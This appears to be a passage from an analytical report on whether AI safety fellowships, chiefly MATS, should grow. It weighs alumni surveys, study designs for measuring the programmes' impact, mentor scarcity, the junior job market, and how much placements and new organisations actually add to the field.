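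MATS was one of the more open programmes. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if nobody who didn't reply was working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Among those who replied, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but combining those two answers hides how confident they were.

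The survey is now old, and Kidd has said MATS is working on an updated impact analysis. A newer alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 was opt-in, and the MATS selection analysis advises treating the survey's results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

At least two programmes outside the audit have followed up rejected applicants. One, Future Academy, was a six-month course on several global problems for students and people early in their careers. It surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, and 14 replied. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, as did 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. With only 14 people in the comparison group, the gap could easily be due to chance. Without that group, though, readers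 might have attributed all of the fellows' career changes to the course.

Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, compared accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to its 2023 residential fellowship after three months. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes the results as disappointing for the money spent, and Leaf stopped giving priority to residential programmes. Neither course resembles a research fellowship closely enough to predict what a study of MATS would find, but the comparisons show that small programmes can run such studies and that the results can change their plans.

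### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity. It needs a score that every applicant received before the decision, and a cut-off that determined who got in. The researcher chooses an outcome, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, and checks who achieved it, using public profiles where possible. Plotting the outcome against the score gives one line for rejected applicants and another for admitted ones. Both lines will probably slope upwards, because people with higher scores tend to do better anyway. But ability shouldn't jump at the cut-off, so if the outcome jumps there, admission is the likely cause.

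Suppose 60% of the people just above the cut-off are working in AI safety after 18 months. If 40% of the people just below it are too, admission raised the chances of those above by 20 percentage points, and 50 more places would lead about ten more people to work in the field. If the figure just below is 58%, the same 50 places would add about one. The rejected applicants look more capable in the second case, but the argument for admitting them is weaker. In either case, the gain would be smaller if some of the additional people took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

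MATS would be awkward to study this way because each stream ranks its own applicants, so a researcher would have to align the lists by each applicant's distance from the last offer. Some rejected applicants also reapply or join another fellowship, which narrows the gap between the accepted and rejected groups. Applicants supplied their information for an admissions decision, so programmes would need their consent or a documented legal basis to use it in research.

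Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a researcher compared the 63 people on the Summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 who only just received offers, and half of the waitlisted group were working in AI safety 18 months later. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points, or 50% against 75%. To detect a gap of 10 points, it would need nearly 400 people in each group, or about six rounds' worth. Regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it fits a line on each side of the cut-off. The 63 people who only just received offers would also be half of everyone with an offer, so many of them wouldn't be close calls.

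Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data because a single cohort is too small, although a pooled result wouldn't show which programmes worked. The audit gives the size of a MATS cohort as 60. That figure is out of date, but even a cohort of 120 is too small.

Kidd objected that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, so MATS needn't be the only reason they get hired. Thomas-Walters replied that this could make a study easier, because researchers can measure how long each person took to find a first job. They could then distinguish someone who found a job in three months from someone who took a year, whereas a check at 18 months would count both as successes.

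### When a few fellows produce most of the impact

One commenter on the audit pointed out that if one fellow in a cohort of 60 produced half of the cohort's impact, a study of people near the cut-off would probably miss most of what the programme achieves. Impact was similarly concentrated in Future Academy's evaluation, where about four of the 21 fellows accounted for most of the total impact score, though Future Academy's own staff estimated the scores.

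Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the biggest difference to people near the cut-off. This is plausible but far from certain. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. If that is right, one exceptional fellow could matter more than a group of those near the cut-off.

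A decision about cohort size should still depend on the effect near the cut-off, because extra places would go to applicants there. Some of them may be exceptional too, which would be hard to measure. If one in 60 were, 63 extra places would admit about one such person, and a study of that size couldn't distinguish the result from luck. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring whether people have a full-time job in AI safety, which would also count that person the same as anyone else with such a job.

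It is unclear how often the cut-off excludes future top performers. One top performer in LawrenceC's data initially had a below-average rating. However, an organiser who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety courses couldn't recall anyone admitted from the bottom 10% of the ratings who went on to perform in the top 10%. In a class of 15, 10% is only one or two people, so such a case would be uncommon even if the ratings didn't predict performance at all.

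### The dispute over randomised admission

A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS run one round in which it chose at random among its best applicants. Those who got in wouldn't differ systematically from those who didn't, so later differences in their careers would be much easier to attribute to the programme.

Kidd opposed this. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he argued that every cohort matters and that even slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm by wasting the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept someone they don't want. The results would also arrive slowly, since he thinks the most valuable outcomes, such as new research organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

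His point about mentors is strong, but his fear of weaker fellows applies mainly to a lottery across a wide range of applicants. MATS could limit the lottery to people whom a mentor considers about equally good. According to the analysis of mentor ratings, fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork. If so, a lottery among close calls would make little difference to the quality of fellows. Another commenter thought that a lottery could be fair if applicants knew about it in advance, though it would still be hard on someone who lost a place at a critical point in their career.

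Thomas-Walters replied that the urgency Kidd described was a reason to prefer a retrospective study. It would use decisions MATS had already made, so no mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort would get worse. The commenter who had proposed the lottery supported the idea but considered it weaker evidence, because a programme could analyse its own data privately and publish only a flattering result. In response, Thomas-Walters suggested publishing the outcome measures and the planned analysis before anyone saw the data. He also suggested that someone who didn't know which applicants had got in should record their outcomes.

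## Whether there are enough mentors and jobs for more fellows

A larger cohort needs more mentors and, afterward, more jobs. Prospective mentors seem plentiful. For Winter 2024-25, MATS heard from 87, who expected to take 223 fellows in total. MATS had planned for a cohort of 80 and ended up with 77.

### Why mentors are scarce although many volunteer

MATS staff aren't experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on a "chain of trust" in which they choose advisers, the advisers rate would-be mentors, and the mentors choose fellows. For that round, MATS invited about 30 experts to advise it. The 12 who were available came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Each scored mentor applicants out of 10, mostly in their own area, and could suggest how many fellows an applicant should have. The median applicant received four ratings.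 MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research.

MATS accepted 38 mentors this way, or 44% of those who applied. Its breakdown by subject covers 86 of the 87 applicants.

| Subject | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
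| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

The overall rate fell from 100% in Summer 2022 to 27% by Winter 2026, according to Kidd's comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*.

Many people volunteer to mentor, but the advisers rate few of them highly. Kidd has said that mentors, not fellows, are MATS's main client, and that the best mentors only want to work with the best fellows. He also thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. If he is right, a programme that doubled its cohort would run short of good mentors before it ran short of good applicants.

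The acceptance rates don't show how severe the shortage is, though. MATS set its cut-offs partly to produce a cohort of 80, so a mentor with an average rating of 6 might have got in if the cohort had been larger. The low rate for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may also reflect a wish to balance research topics. Interpretability had featured in 52% of fellows' final presentations a year earlier, and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* announced a move away from it. MATS could compare how fellows do under lower-rated and top-rated mentors to find out what it would lose by accepting lower-rated ones, but no such comparison seems to be public.

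Outsiders can't easily check the ratings either. One commenter complained that statistics about the advisers' fields and employers were no basis for trust, and MATS later named ten of the twelve. They included Nanda and Hobbhahn, who have both been MATS mentors. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Even so, a few established researchers have a large say in who mentors, and they may favour the kinds of work they already know.

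The supply of mentors has grown since then. MATS went from 38 mentors in Winter 2024-25 to 100 in Summer 2026, while its cohort grew from 77 to about 120. It may have counted co-mentors differently in the two rounds, but it has evidently found many more mentors it is willing to accept. Other fellowships may have lost some of these mentors to MATS. In the Winter 2023-24 survey, some mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for a different programme.

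### How far research managers stretch mentors' time

Good mentors could also take more fellows each, but this would leave them less time for research. For 95% of mentors in Winter 2023-24, an additional fellow would have slowed their own projects. Rocket and colleagues report that MATS couldn't fund as many fellows that winter as its chosen mentors wanted, and that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour paid for about 18 more places. They described the applicants MATS had narrowly rejected as generally quite talented. More money would therefore have paid for more places with mentors MATS had already chosen. A year later, some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS couldn't fully make up the difference from its waiting list.

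Research managers take some work off mentors. The role grew out of a trial in which a staff member met weekly with each of the mentor Ethan Perez's fellows, asked what was holding up the project and sent Perez a report. He said the reports gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins.

Most mentors gained less. The median mentor in Winter 2023-24 reported that research management helped them accomplish 10% more and gave them four more productive hours, and valued the service at $3,000. The median fellow also reported accomplishing 10% more, and gained ten hours. The mentors' four hours probably cover the whole ten-week round. If so, they would be about a fifth of the time needed for one more fellow, since the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the round. These are mentors' own estimates, and the service was new then, so research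 managers may have become more useful since. But this evidence suggests that research managers mainly help existing fellows do better and do little to increase the number of fellows a mentor can take.

Research manager is also among the hardest senior research posts to fill, according to Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, although a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher.

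### The job market for junior researchers

Employers are short of supervisors too. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to train them. Even organisations with money to hire therefore turn people away and wait for someone who can work independently from the start. Internal headcount limits also prevented hiring at some larger organisations.

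Because a bad hire would do them serious harm, these employers trust a colleague's experience of working with someone more than interviews or publications. A fellowship provides that experience because it is a long trial. Some employers wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to show who can work without close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Short trials could give more applicants near the cut-off a chance to prove themselves, but they wouldn't create any jobs.

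Organisations still mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. But they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. They had found that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors tend to accept. The interviews only give impressions, and MATS has an interest in how people see fellowships. However, this forecast is unlikely to be self-serving, because MATS mostly places people in this kind of work. The forecast is also a year old, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that demand may fall sooner.

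Job advertisements from 2026 support the same conclusion. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Some of the remaining 48% may also have been open to juniors, so 6% is a minimum. The count covers only advertised jobs, and its compiler thinks it understates how hard the field is to enter because many senior posts are never advertised. But mentors may also hire former fellows without advertising, so the count could miss the main way fellows enter the field.

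### What placement figures leave out

Fellows appear to do well in the job market. In its call for the Winter 2026 round, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. A year later, in its call for Winter 2027, it reported 75% for those who had graduated before 2026. The 2025 graduates may have found it harder to get jobs, or they may just have had less time to look. MATS didn't state in either call how many alumni it had traced or what it counted as safety work.

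Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay also put the share working in AI safety at about 80%, but he judged this by eye and called the result a rough guide. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. The sample also included some people who were still fellows.

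His count of repeat fellowships is more reliable. He found that 72 people (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was highest at ERA, a similar programme in Cambridge, at 20.2%, compared with 6.9% at MATS. Clay considered repeat fellowships inefficient. A commenter replied that some people may need six months instead of three to change careers. Even if so, each of them takes a second place that could have gone to a newcomer.

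An 80% placement rate is also hard to reconcile with Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. According to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risk from AI. If the number is 3,000 and the field grows by 25% a year, as Kidd estimated for researchers, it would add 750 people in a year, but 80% of 2,000 fellows is 1,600.

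Some fellows already work in the field, some are students who won't look for a job yet, and some complete two fellowships in a year. People who leave their jobs also free up posts. The field may be larger than these estimates, since Żurek found no reliable count for 2026. But unless these factors make up the difference, most fellowships must be placing far fewer than 80% of their fellows, or soon will be.

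### When a placement adds to the field

Even an accurate placement rate wouldn't show how much a fellowship adds to the field. Thomas-Walters, who audited the programmes, argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow wouldn't have got a job in the field anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good.

Suppose a programme adds 100 places and 75 of the additional fellows get jobs in AI safety. If 45 of them would have got such jobs anyway, 30 got jobs because of the fellowship. If employers would otherwise have filled 20 of those 30 posts with equally good applicants, the programme has added ten people to the field.

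Some MATS fellows might have entered AI safety without the program. At the start of the Winter 2023-24 round, 24% said they would otherwise have spent the winter on independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they would have done it with one, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so these groups may overlap. Plans for one winter don't show what careers the fellows would have had, but a sizeable minority were already moving into the field.

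There is much less evidence about who else employers could have hired. The closest Thomas-Walters found was a report by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of 15 placements where the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the candidate. Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, say research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. If that is true, most junior research placements probably fail this part of the test, because the employer could have hired a similar candidate.

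*Where do MATS alumni go?*, one of the unsigned analyses of MATS's records, draws on the 2025 alumni survey. Of the 123 respondents, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more useful to any employer, but a better résumé mostly helps one candidate beat another, and having MATS on it would help less if many more people did too.

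A placement that fails the test may still let the fellow start work months earlier or save the employer time searching. These are smaller benefits than an additional researcher, so they give less reason to pay for more places.

### Whether alumni create enough jobs

Supporters of growth can reply that the number of jobs isn't fixed, because some fellows start organisations and hire others. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. This is plausible, given that mentors judged that 16% of the 56 fellows they evaluated in Winter 2023-24 could found a research organisation.

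However, organisations often have several co-founders, so the number of organisations matters more than the number of founders. MATS counts 631 alumni and more than 30 initiatives, or about one for every 21 people. At that rate, 100 more fellows would start about five, and each would have to employ 15 people to provide 75 jobs. A few might grow much larger, and the rate should rise because recent alumni have had little time to found anything. But applicants near the cut-off may be less likely than the average fellow to start something that lasts.

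Some of these organisations might also have existed without MATS. Hobbhahn believes Apollo wouldn't have, but Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus said that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, more than a year later. Żurek looked for solid evidence that the field has too few founders and found none. She guessed that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year and that perhaps only a few of those achieve much.

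In his exchange with Kidd, Habryka agreed that many more people should start organisations, but not that the field needs them in order to grow. He argued that if the aim is just to employ more people, large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already hire plenty, though he thought the consequences would often be bad. More than 35% of Anthropic's fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time. Habryka also expected that young people urged to start something would end up selling training environments to big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, and about 150 organisations that he thought promoted AI safety.

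A new organisation needs experienced staff, so it may worsen the shortage of supervisors at first, though it can ease it later. Apollo, for example, came out of MATS, and by the Winter 2024-25 round Hobbhahn was helping MATS choose its mentors.

### Senior people and generalists

The value of an extra place therefore depends heavily on who fills it. Żurek concluded that new programmes would still do a lot of good if they trained more senior people or prepared fellows for jobs that employers struggle to fill. Few programmes teach information security, for example, although an analysis she cites found that nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required it.

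The largest shortage may be of generalists, who run programmes, manage people and build organisations. Kairos and Constellation say that posts outside research often draw hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements. They count about seven fellowships for such work, with around 300 fellows in 2026. They run a programme for generalists, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but Żurek's review also lists operations and field-building among the hardest posts to fill.

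Part of the shortage may come from how employers choose candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 2026 interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One post attracted 670 applications, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people a round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they preferred a vacancy to the risk of a bad hire. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Employers' caution has some basis, since another organisation found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

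Ordinary fellowships don't suit many of these people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that someone with an established career would have to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. It proposes instead inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, then offering grants to those who want to switch careers and matching them with co-founders. A commenter objected that the sacrifice helps select committed people, but conceded that family obligations can stop committed people too.

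Two new programmes are aimed at founders and generalists. The Generator Residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, planned to take 15 to 30 people for about three months in summer 2026. MATS added a founding and field-building track that autumn because it believes there are more promising ideas than managers to carry them out. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* lists founders, chief executives and programme directors among the track's mentors. The track can therefore expand without taking much time from research mentors, although good managers are scarce as well. One stream looks for people who have helped a start-up grow, spent five years at a top consultancy or led a fellowship. The track's first fellows finished the main programme on 4 December 2026, and the residency aims to place most of its job-seekers within a year of finishing in August. It is therefore too early to tell whether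 either programme gets generalists into the posts that employers can't fill.
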